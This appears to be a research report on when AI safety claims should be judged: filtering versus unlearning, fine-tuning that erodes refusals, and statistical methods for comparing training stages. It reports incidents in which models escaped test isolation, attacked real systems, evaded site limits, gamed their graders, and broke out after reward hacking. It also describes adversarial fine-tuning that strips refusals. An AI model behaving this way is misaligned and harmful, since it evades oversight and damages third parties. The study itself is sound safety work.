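A model that refuses to help with a task may still know how to do it. Developers can try to remove knowledge that could contribute to serious harm, such as some areas of biology, either by leaving it out of pretraining or by suppressing it afterwards.

*Deep Ignorance* compared data filtering mainly with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of the two filters removed between 8 and 10 per cent of the documents. Before any further training, the two methods gave similar results. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when each answer was scored separately.

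The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though this data had nothing to do with the hazard. The filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge didn't change. The filtered models also held up well against deliberate retraining on scientific text related to the hazard, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier post-training safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

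Shang and colleagues found the same pattern, with a reversal. They removed biological knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model either with a standard unlearning method or by transfer from a *Deep Ignorance* model. The figures are accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where lower is better and guessing gives about 25 per cent.

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining (the teacher) | 24.6 | 25.2 |
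| Standard unlearning | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Transfer from the filtered model | 31.3 | 32.0 |

A developer who tested only at release would have chosen standard unlearning, which was 3.3 points better at that stage but 4.3 points worse after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been there after unlearning. The transfer reduced general ability more, to an average of 51.4 per cent on four tests, compared with 56.9 per cent for standard unlearning.

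Filtering has limits too. The 300 million tokens of retraining amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, and anyone able to run that much could run more. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the retraining set and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied information together.

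A model may also infer what a filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, small models learned invented facts about which compounds have which effects. One filter removed statements that answer "what causes this harm?" but kept warnings about compounds' harmful side effects, which contain the same facts in reverse. After harmless fine-tuning, the model answered 43.2 per cent of the forbidden questions. Removing the warnings as well brought this close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that a model cannot easily infer from the remaining text.

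*Deep Ignorance* also reports fine-tuning attacks on filtered models from Maini and colleagues, which were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered models. This fits the paper's distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies.

### Agents that stayed safe

The main contrary result concerns agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of medicine without saying by how much, and a safe agent asks instead of guessing. A judge model scores the safety and helpfulness of each attempt separately, each from 0 to 3.

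Plaut expected four finished open models to start out safe and to become less safe with helpfulness training. Instead, they were unsafe from the beginning, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. The developers' own safety training had apparently not carried over to this kind of task. Plaut therefore trained the models for safety with DPO, then for helpfulness with DPO, and computed

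persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help).

S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_safe is the score after safety training alone. A value of 1 means that the second stage did no damage, and 0 means that it erased everything the first stage had added.

For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over two judges, the scores were 2.39, 1.495 and 2.46, so

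persistence = (2.39 − 1.495) / (2.46 − 1.495) ≈ 0.93.

The average over the four models was 0.84. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap in these tasks, but has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak. Weak helpfulness training would be unlikely to undo much of the earlier safety training, and the published scores give this explanation some support. In the setting used for the example above, safety training raised the four models' average safety score by about 1.05 points, while the helpfulness training that followed raised their average helpfulness score by only about 0.14. For Llama, helpfulness training alone lowered helpfulness from about 2.26 to 1.95.

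### Safety training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward harmful behaviour outright, and earlier safety training may then limit what the model learns. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 finished models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users approved of responses that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured

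gap = harm score with these users − harm score with other users,

and took its highest value during training.

Larger models developed smaller gaps when they played a therapist (rank correlation −0.84), but bigger gaps when they acted as a general chatbot giving similar advice (+0.81) or when users wanted agreement with their politics (+0.72).

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the general chatbot resemble the therapist. Giving it the therapist's role was enough to remove the positive correlation. When they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed hints from the users' writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for care, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

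Safety training itself made a difference in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter base models developed gaps as large as those of the smallest finished models, while finished models of about 7 billion parameters developed little or no gap. The researchers did not report this comparison for the other two settings. Larger models did more harm in those settings, possibly because they are better at reading users, so the experiment doesn't show that safety training made anything worse.

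Testing the models before reinforcement learning would not have revealed the risk. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero in the therapy setting, but the 4-billion-parameter model finished with a larger gap than the two smaller models in its family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks examined also failed to predict the outcome. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the gap well in the general advice setting (−0.87).

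### Which differences in design matter

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers express the result. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on GSM8K without any safety training would comply with 75 per cent of harmful requests. The model with ordinary safety post-training in Shang and colleagues' comparison went from 2.58 to 14.16 per cent, which gives a persistence of

(75 − 14.16) / (75 − 2.58) ≈ 0.84.

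That is exactly Plaut's average, yet the attack success rate rose more than fivefold. The same model can be described as having kept most of its safety gain or as giving harmful answers five times as often.

The kind of later training also matters. SFT on GSM8K can weaken a model's habit of refusing, even though the subject is harmless, because it trains the model on answers that someone else wrote and that all begin by complying. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so if safety training has made harmful answers rare, there are few to reinforce. This may explain the protection in the therapy setting. Plaut's helpfulness training used pairs of recorded attempts, and helpfulness and safety were almost unrelated across those attempts (R² of 0.01), so the data did not systematically favor less safe answers.

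"Safety" also means different things in these experiments. In the GSM8K studies, it means refusing a harmful request, which depends heavily on how the answer begins. In ToolEmu, it usually means checking before acting, and an outright refusal can be unsafe, such as when the user needs firefighters sent to a burning building. An agent makes such choices throughout a task, so its safety may depend less on the first few tokens, though Plaut did not test this. Fine-tuning the safety-trained agents on GSM8K and repeating the ToolEmu tests would help show whether their safety is more durable or the helpfulness training was too mild to damage it.

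## The stage at which a safety claim should be judged

A developer who calls a model safe may mean the product that customers use, the model inside it, or any version that others might later train from that model. A good result for one doesn't show that the others are safe, since fine-tuning on school mathematics can undo a model's refusals. People who assess models disagree about which result should count.

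A rough calculation shows how far the results can differ. If someone asks for help with a dangerous task, the chance that they get it is about

P(harmful help) = a × r × f,

where a is the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, r is the chance that it tries instead of refusing, and f is the chance that its answer gets past any filters around it. The figures below are invented and describe a single model.

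| What the assessor tests | a | r | f | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The model without refusals or filters | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The worst version that others can make | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| An unfinished version inside the company | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 12% |

All four results can be correct at once. The formula covers only cases where someone asks for something harmful, so a model that causes harm unasked while working on a harmless task needs separate tests.

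### The product people use

The argument for testing the product is that its users never use the model by itself. Released Claude models run with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testing the model without these classifiers would overstate what an ordinary customer can get from it. It could also understate the danger if the product adds a tool, such as web search, that the model lacked in the test.

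Much existing practice follows this reasoning. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the company's methods, and under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), monitoring after release informs later risk assessments.

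A company usually runs several versions of its product at once. Anthropic gives cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners models with reduced safeguards, and contractors can have different access again. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran on that route for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data, but Anthropic could not have learned what these contractors could do by testing the public product.

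A result for a product can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or a system prompt, even if the weights stay the same.

### The model without its refusals

On a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, because it refused to answer. A version they had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the human experts. A developer who mistook the zero for a lack of ability would have seen little need for other safeguards, and anyone who got past the refusals would have found an ability that nobody had measured.

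This is why many company policies set their safeguards according to ability. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as one shared element the intention to test in ways that do not underestimate what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

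Even with refusals removed, weak tools, poor prompts or too few attempts can hide an ability, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a high score is that it has it. The score is also a poor measure of the risk from a well-protected product, since equally able models can have very different safeguards.

Tests can also do damage. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run such evaluations without internet access by default, check the isolation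 before they start, and monitor runs as they happen.

### What others can turn the model into

Other people can train an open-weight model further after its release, and the developer can't recall it if something goes wrong. A safety claim should therefore be judged against the most dangerous model that somebody could plausibly make from the published weights. OpenAI accepts this reasoning in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and commits to testing a reasonable range of the changes a malicious person could make.

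For the gpt-oss release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to produce that worst version in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of $1 million to $10 million, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. On OpenAI's own tests, the resulting models scored lower overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In outside biology tests, they did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

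This is much better evidence about an open-weight release than a refusal rate is. An attacker with less money and expertise than OpenAI would probably do worse. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. If anything, this made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did. However, they tested a near-final checkpoint of similar ability instead of the exact release, and they did not test self-improvement, where they considered the model far from the High threshold.

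The result also depends on what attackers could do in 2025. Better training methods can later allow attackers to make the model more dangerous, when its weights are already public. Comparing a new release with existing open models has a further weakness, because if each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to one too large to pass any single assessment.

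The worst imaginable customisation is usually too severe a test for a closed model. The developer keeps the weights, so unless someone steals them, customers can change the model only through services the developer runs.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the related question of when a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's legal duties under European law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the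 Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the threshold does not apply to the original developer, because any further training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle.

A third of the original compute is far more than it takes to change a model's safety. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, a third would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times the 300 million used in the deliberate retraining they withstood. The rules may not cover research models this small, but the ratio would be similar for larger ones. A person who removes a model's refusals with a short fine-tune will therefore rarely become its provider. The original developer's assessment may then be the only one made under these rules, which makes it more important that the developer considers customisation before release.

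### Harm before release

All of these tests can come too late. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. A rule that required testing only before release would not have covered that model.

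Less serious cases also occur in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, so they are better evidence that harm can occur before release than that it is common or severe. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

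OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Unfinished models have not completed their safety training, may run in much larger groups than any customer would use, and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

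Staff use is a large change because it lets the model reach the internet, company messages and source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. It adds tests before public release, including tests by outside organisations for its most capable models.

Monitoring is still needed even with the reviews. On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

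Watching models before release also reveals faults that planned tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Anthropic found a problem even earlier, during reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign that it was trying to please its grader. Because Anthropic caught this during training, it could discard three days of training and resume from an earlier checkpoint, which it did, instead of having to correct a finished model after release.

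Some rules already apply before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level, as its *Path to Astra* announced. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

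The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models also extends beyond release. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that model evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the commitments published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also decide, based on the risks, whether to proceed with a model's development as well as its sale or use.

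Tests during training are a poor substitute for later ones, though, because later training may remove a fault or create a new one. A model may also have a clean record mainly because it was isolated. If it could not reach the internet, the lack of attacks there is no evidence of what it would do with access.

### Matching the stage to the claim

The right stage depends on the claim, because "safe" covers several claims that fail in different ways. A developer should first state its claim, and then test it at the stage where it could fail.

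| Claim | What to test | Later training the claim must survive |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model without refusals or filters, with good tools and many attempts | Anything that people with access could plausibly do to add the ability |
| The model will refuse harmful requests | The finished model with the safeguards its users will have, including under attack | Every kind of customisation on offer, including benign fine-tuning |
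| The model is disposed to behave well | Every version that can affect the real world, on unfamiliar tasks where misbehaviour would pay | The rest of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, and then customisation |
| A training method improves safety | Two models that differ only in the method, at several stages | The rest of the developer's pipeline, and benign fine-tuning if customers will do any |

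A claim about ability covers a whole set of possible versions. If T is the set of changes that people could plausibly make, A(t) is the model's ability after change t, and A\* is the level that would be dangerous, the claim is

max A(t) < A\*, over all t in T.

A single version above A\* refutes the claim, but a true claim of this kind gives strong protection. If the model would succeed at a dangerous task only 1 per cent of the time even after the worst change in T, the chance of harmful help on one attempt can't exceed 1 per cent, however many refusals and filters someone removes.

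A claim that a model will refuse unsafe requests is weaker, because it depends on what the user can change. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero with little loss of general ability. Developers therefore should not promise that an open-weight model will still refuse after a determined user retrains it. They could still promise that refusals will survive ordinary customisation, which matters to a business that wants to fine-tune a model without accidentally making it dangerous.

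Claims about disposition need more varied tests, because a model may behave well only to please its grader or only because it has had no chance to do otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can strengthen the motive to please the grader, so an assessor has to repeat the tests after that stage.

A good score for one finished model cannot show that a training method improves safety, because that claim is comparative. Anthropic made such a comparison to study the effect of faulty reinforcement learning tasks. Its researchers trained a model on 80 task environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

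This is good evidence that training on faulty tasks can cause harmful behaviour, but less direct evidence that repairing such tasks makes the finished model safer. To test this directly, researchers would need to give a second model the same amount of training on repaired tasks, then put both models through the remaining post-training. Anthropic also found that alignment training can greatly reduce cheating, so the difference between the two models might shrink before release.

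### A closed model and an open-weight model

Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, affected real systems in AISI's tests, so one of the claims in the table, that the model lacks the dangerous ability, cannot be made about its offensive cyber ability. Its safety has to come from restricted access, safeguards and its own disposition.

The refusal claim has to be made separately for each group of users. Claude Fable 5 is generally released, with classifiers that guard against dangerous cyber help. Partners use Mythos 5 without these safeguards. Tests of Fable 5 with its classifiers can support a claim about its customers, but for Mythos 5, Anthropic needs evidence about who the partners are, how it monitors them and how the model behaves without the classifiers.

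Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, which is strong evidence against a general claim that it is disposed to behave well. Anthropic makes a narrower claim about four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

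That is plausible, but the published evidence only partly tests it. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the same four. The transcripts included many evaluations outside cybersecurity, which makes the search more informative. But they came largely from testing and training, and the scan looked for signs of internet access, so its results are weaker evidence about how customers' agents behave. Anthropic also edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so its mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

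Later customisation is easier to manage when a model is closed. The developer knows which fine-tuning methods it offers, can test a customised model before serving it, and can withdraw it afterwards.

For gpt-oss-120b, the order of difficulty is almost the opposite. OpenAI has reasonable evidence for the inability claim, as long as it limits the claim to biology and cybersecurity, the High threshold, an attacker with a certain budget, and the methods of 2025. It has no basis for claiming that the model will refuse harmful requests from everyone who downloads it. A claim about disposition can cover only the version OpenAI published, because others can change that disposition. In the experiment that trained gpt-oss to cheat, the training greatly increased the model's tendency to side with its grader.

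OpenAI makes this distinction in the model card. Most of its performance results describe the default model, while the assessment of catastrophic misuse also uses the adversarially fine-tuned versions. Both kinds of test are sound, but it would be a mistake to treat the default refusal results as evidence about catastrophic misuse, or the worst-case results as evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

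### When nobody can test every customisation

Developers can fairly object that a model can be customised in unlimited ways, including with data and fine-tuning methods that do not exist yet. No developer could make a safety claim if it had to hold after every possible customisation.

No experiment could show that a model is tamper-proof, but a narrower claim can still be useful. If researchers report that filtered knowledge did not return after 300 million tokens of retraining, readers know what was tested and can judge whether a likely attacker could do more.

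The way to choose the tests also depends on who will do the customising. Ordinary customers are not trying to make the model dangerous, so a developer can test a sample of realistic uses. If 30 randomly chosen customisations all stay safe, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 9.5 per cent of such customisations are unsafe, because

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

With 60, the figure falls to about 4.9 per cent. The calculation works only if the sample resembles what customers do, so thirty versions of school mathematics would provide little evidence about customers who train agents.

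Sampling gives no such assurance against attackers, because they will look for the one method that works. The developer should therefore attack the model as strongly as it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can reasonably assume that most weaker attacks would achieve less, but an outsider may think of a method that its experts missed. Inviting outsiders to attack the model before release reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

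The remaining uncertainty matters more when the developer cannot undo its decision. A company that finds a new attack on a closed model can change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do neither once it has released the weights, so it needs a wider margin between the most dangerous version it has managed to make and the level it considers dangerous. If its best attempt is just below that level, a modest improvement in training methods could push the model past it, and the company would do better to keep the weights private.

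## How to design and report a study across stages

Many of the reversals described so far rest on one training run per model and on gaps of a point or two. Researchers can find out which are real by running a simple statistical test, accounting for noise, and reporting more fully what they tested and when.

### A test for reversals

In a reversal between stages s and t, model A's lead over model B, D, changes sign. Both D(s) and D(t) are estimates, so researchers need evidence that each lies on its own side of zero. If SE is the standard error of a difference, the rule is

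D(s)/SE(s) > 1.645 and D(t)/SE(t) < −1.645, or the other way round.

This is the same as requiring both 90 per cent confidence intervals to exclude zero, on opposite sides.

The rule comes from medicine, where a treatment may help one group of patients and harm another. Statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, and Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985. SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* gives the formulas. For each group, the test squares the difference divided by its standard error. It adds up these squares separately for the positive and the negative differences, and takes the smaller total, Q. With only two groups, or two training stages, the p-value reduces to

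p = 1 − Φ(√Q),

where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution. The p-value therefore depends only on the weaker of the two differences. Researchers who require both 95 per cent intervals to exclude zero are running a stricter test, with a false-positive rate of at most 2.5 per cent.

The test assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Using the same questions at both stages will often make the errors positively correlated, but the test is still valid then. If the correlation is negative, the test can produce too many false positives. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles mention an extension for correlated estimates in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (2014).

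A significant change in D does not by itself establish a reversal. Bayman and colleagues give an example from a 1,001-patient trial of whether cooling the body during brain surgery improves recovery. Among men, 69 per cent recovered well with cooling and 57 per cent without it. Among women, the figures were 64 and 66 per cent. The effect differed significantly between the sexes (p = 0.03), but the test for a reversal was not significant (p > 0.2), because the true effect among women could easily have been zero or positive.

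The same thing can happen between training stages. Suppose A leads B by 5 points before post-training and trails by 0.5 afterwards, with a standard error of 1 point each time. The change of 5.5 points is almost four times its own standard error, so post-training clearly shrank A's lead. But the final difference is half a standard error from zero, so A may still be slightly better.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference matters. In a Bayesian analysis of the cooling trial, Bayman and colleagues estimated the probability of a reversal of any size at 64 per cent, up from 16 per cent before taking the data into account. When they counted only differences of about 10 points or more in each direction, the probability was effectively zero.

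Researchers who claim that an effect has faded should test that claim directly, since a non-significant difference at the later stage may only mean that the experiment was too small. They can choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points, and check that the whole 90 per cent interval for the later difference lies between −2 and +2. If it doesn't, they should call the result unresolved. A claim that an effect is delayed needs the same check at the earlier stage.

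Reversals are hard to detect because the difference at each of the two stages must be statistically significant. If the true differences are +3 and −2 points and each standard error is 1 point, the test detects the reversal only about 58 per cent of the time. False reversals are also easy to find by searching through many pairs of training recipes, and seven recipes give 21 pairs. Researchers should therefore name the pair they will compare before they see the final scores, or confirm a surprising reversal with new training runs.

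### Scores near the top or bottom of a scale

Unlike the other patterns, a genuine change of order does not depend on the units of the score. If A scores higher than B on accuracy, it also scores higher on any measure that always rises with accuracy. Changing to such a measure therefore leaves the sign of D unchanged at each stage, even if different stages use different rescalings.

Whether a model's lead shrinks or grows between stages can depend on the scale. Suppose A and B score 50 and 40 per cent as base models, and 95 and 92 per cent after post-training. A's lead falls from 10 percentage points to 3. But on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the lead rises from 0.41 to 0.50. The lead also grows when measured by the ratio of error rates, since A's error rate falls from five sixths of B's to five eighths.

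Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers who measure the probability of a response must specify how it relates to the underlying quantity they care about. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* describes interactions that appear or disappear with the choice of scale, including on scales with a floor or a ceiling. Researchers who find a fading effect should therefore check whether both models score close to the maximum and, if so, repeat the comparison on harder questions.

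This protection for reversals applies only when every stage uses the same test, scored on the same scale. It also fails for an average over several benchmarks, because rescaling one benchmark can change which model has the higher average.

### How noise reorders close competitors

Close competitors often swap places even when nothing about them has changed. A score of 60 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If A is truly 1 point better than B at both stages, and the errors are independent, B will come out ahead at any one stage with probability

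p = Φ(−1 / (1.5√2)) ≈ 0.32.

The observed order will differ between the two stages with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 43 per cent. With a true lead of 5 points, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

The top-ranked checkpoint is especially likely to drop relative to the others at the next stage. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above the average by luck. After post-training, that checkpoint will on average score no better than the others, so post-training may appear to have harmed the best base model. If the real differences between checkpoints are as large as the noise, about half of the leader's advantage will disappear. Researchers can measure this effect by testing the leader again on new questions before any post-training.

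Rankings of the 801-30B checkpoints show how easily noise and trends can mislead. Among the ten later checkpoints, the first seven base scores in *No Second Run* lie within 0.36 points of each other, so the leader's fall to sixth place after SFT needs no special explanation. The rank correlations between the two stages can be tested with

t = ρ √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)],

which approximately follows a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

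| Checkpoints | ρ | t | p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 earlier | 0.796 | 4.36 | 0.001 | 0.44 to 0.94 |
| 10 later | 0.438 | 1.38 | 0.21 | −0.27 to 0.84 |

The later correlation is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. The two correlations also don't differ significantly (p is about 0.2), so these data don't establish that base scores became less informative as training went on.

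Even the p-value of 0.001 is too optimistic, because the calculation treats the checkpoints as independent. They come from one run, and neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training. Any two scores that rise during training will be correlated across checkpoints, even if neither helps to choose between neighbours. A rough check is to count how often the two scores move in the same direction from one checkpoint to the next. They did so in 6 of 12 steps in the earlier group, the number expected by chance, and in 6 of 9 in the later group. Small steps are mostly noise, so this does not show that base scores are useless. But the high correlation in the earlier group is mainly evidence that more training raised both scores.

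### Counting individual questions

Two models can have the same average score and answer different questions correctly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question, across nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They define

F = share of questions right before and wrong after,
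G = share of questions wrong before and right after.

F measures forgetting, and G measures backward transfer, which occurs when later training improves an earlier ability. The change in average accuracy is G − F, so large losses and gains can cancel out.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning, from the 2025 version of Harmon and colleagues' paper. The figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing.

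| Subject | Forgotten | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | +12.0 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | +6.1 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | −9.8 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | −21.4 |
| All subjects | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |

Someone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that instruction tuning had changed almost nothing. (The "culture" category consists of just two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so it is a narrow measure of cultural knowledge.)

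Guessing complicates these counts. A model may guess correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They then estimate the forgetting due to chance as

F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

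and subtract it from F. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 per cent and F is 10 per cent. The share of lucky guesses before was 0.2/3, or 6.7 per cent, so F_chance is 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 per cent, and the corrected figure is 8 per cent. (The paper gives about 6 per cent for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

This correction probably removes too little. It assumes that a question on which the model guessed is no more likely than any other to go wrong later, but a model that still doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will guess wrong three times in four. A model that scores 80 per cent both times and knows exactly the same answers guesses on 26.7 per cent of the questions, and it will guess right first and wrong later on 5 per cent of all questions. The correction removes only 1.3 of those 5 points, so 3.7 per cent of questions still appear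 forgotten when the model has forgotten nothing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation leaves about 4.6 points in each of the two overall totals, if every question had four options and every guess was independent. The net changes are unaffected, because the error is the same in both directions.

A better control is to test one checkpoint twice, with newly sampled answers or the options in a different order, and count how many answers change. Researchers can then compare this baseline with the number of answers that change after training.

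An answer that seems forgotten may also still be in the model. Harmon and colleagues describe a test in which a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed much of this apparent forgetting. Question-level counts also cover only the questions in the test. *CapTrack* (2026) extends the measurement of forgetting to a model's default behaviour and its ability to follow required formats.

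Question-level results make the test for reversals more sensitive too. If A alone answers b questions correctly out of N, and B alone answers c, then

D = (b − c)/N and SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N.

With 1,000 questions, b = 80 and c = 50, D is 3 points and its standard error is 1.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points at an accuracy of 60 per cent, and the same lead would not be significant. This formula accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs.

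### Proposed norms

The following norms would address most of the problems in the studies discussed so far. "Arms" are the models that differ in the training choice under study.

| Norm | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the measurement stage in the headline claim | Readers may otherwise assume that a result for base models holds for finished ones | None |
| Test before and after the next training stage | One measurement can't show whether an effect persists, fades or reverses | One more training stage and another round of tests |
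| Use one test in one format at every stage where possible | A change of test can look like a reversal | A format that suits both stages may suit neither perfectly |
| Give every arm the same post-training, with the learning rate tuned for each | One fixed rate may favour one arm | Several fine-tuning runs per arm |
| Repeat training with different random seeds | A small gap between single runs may be luck | Low for SFT, very high for pretraining |
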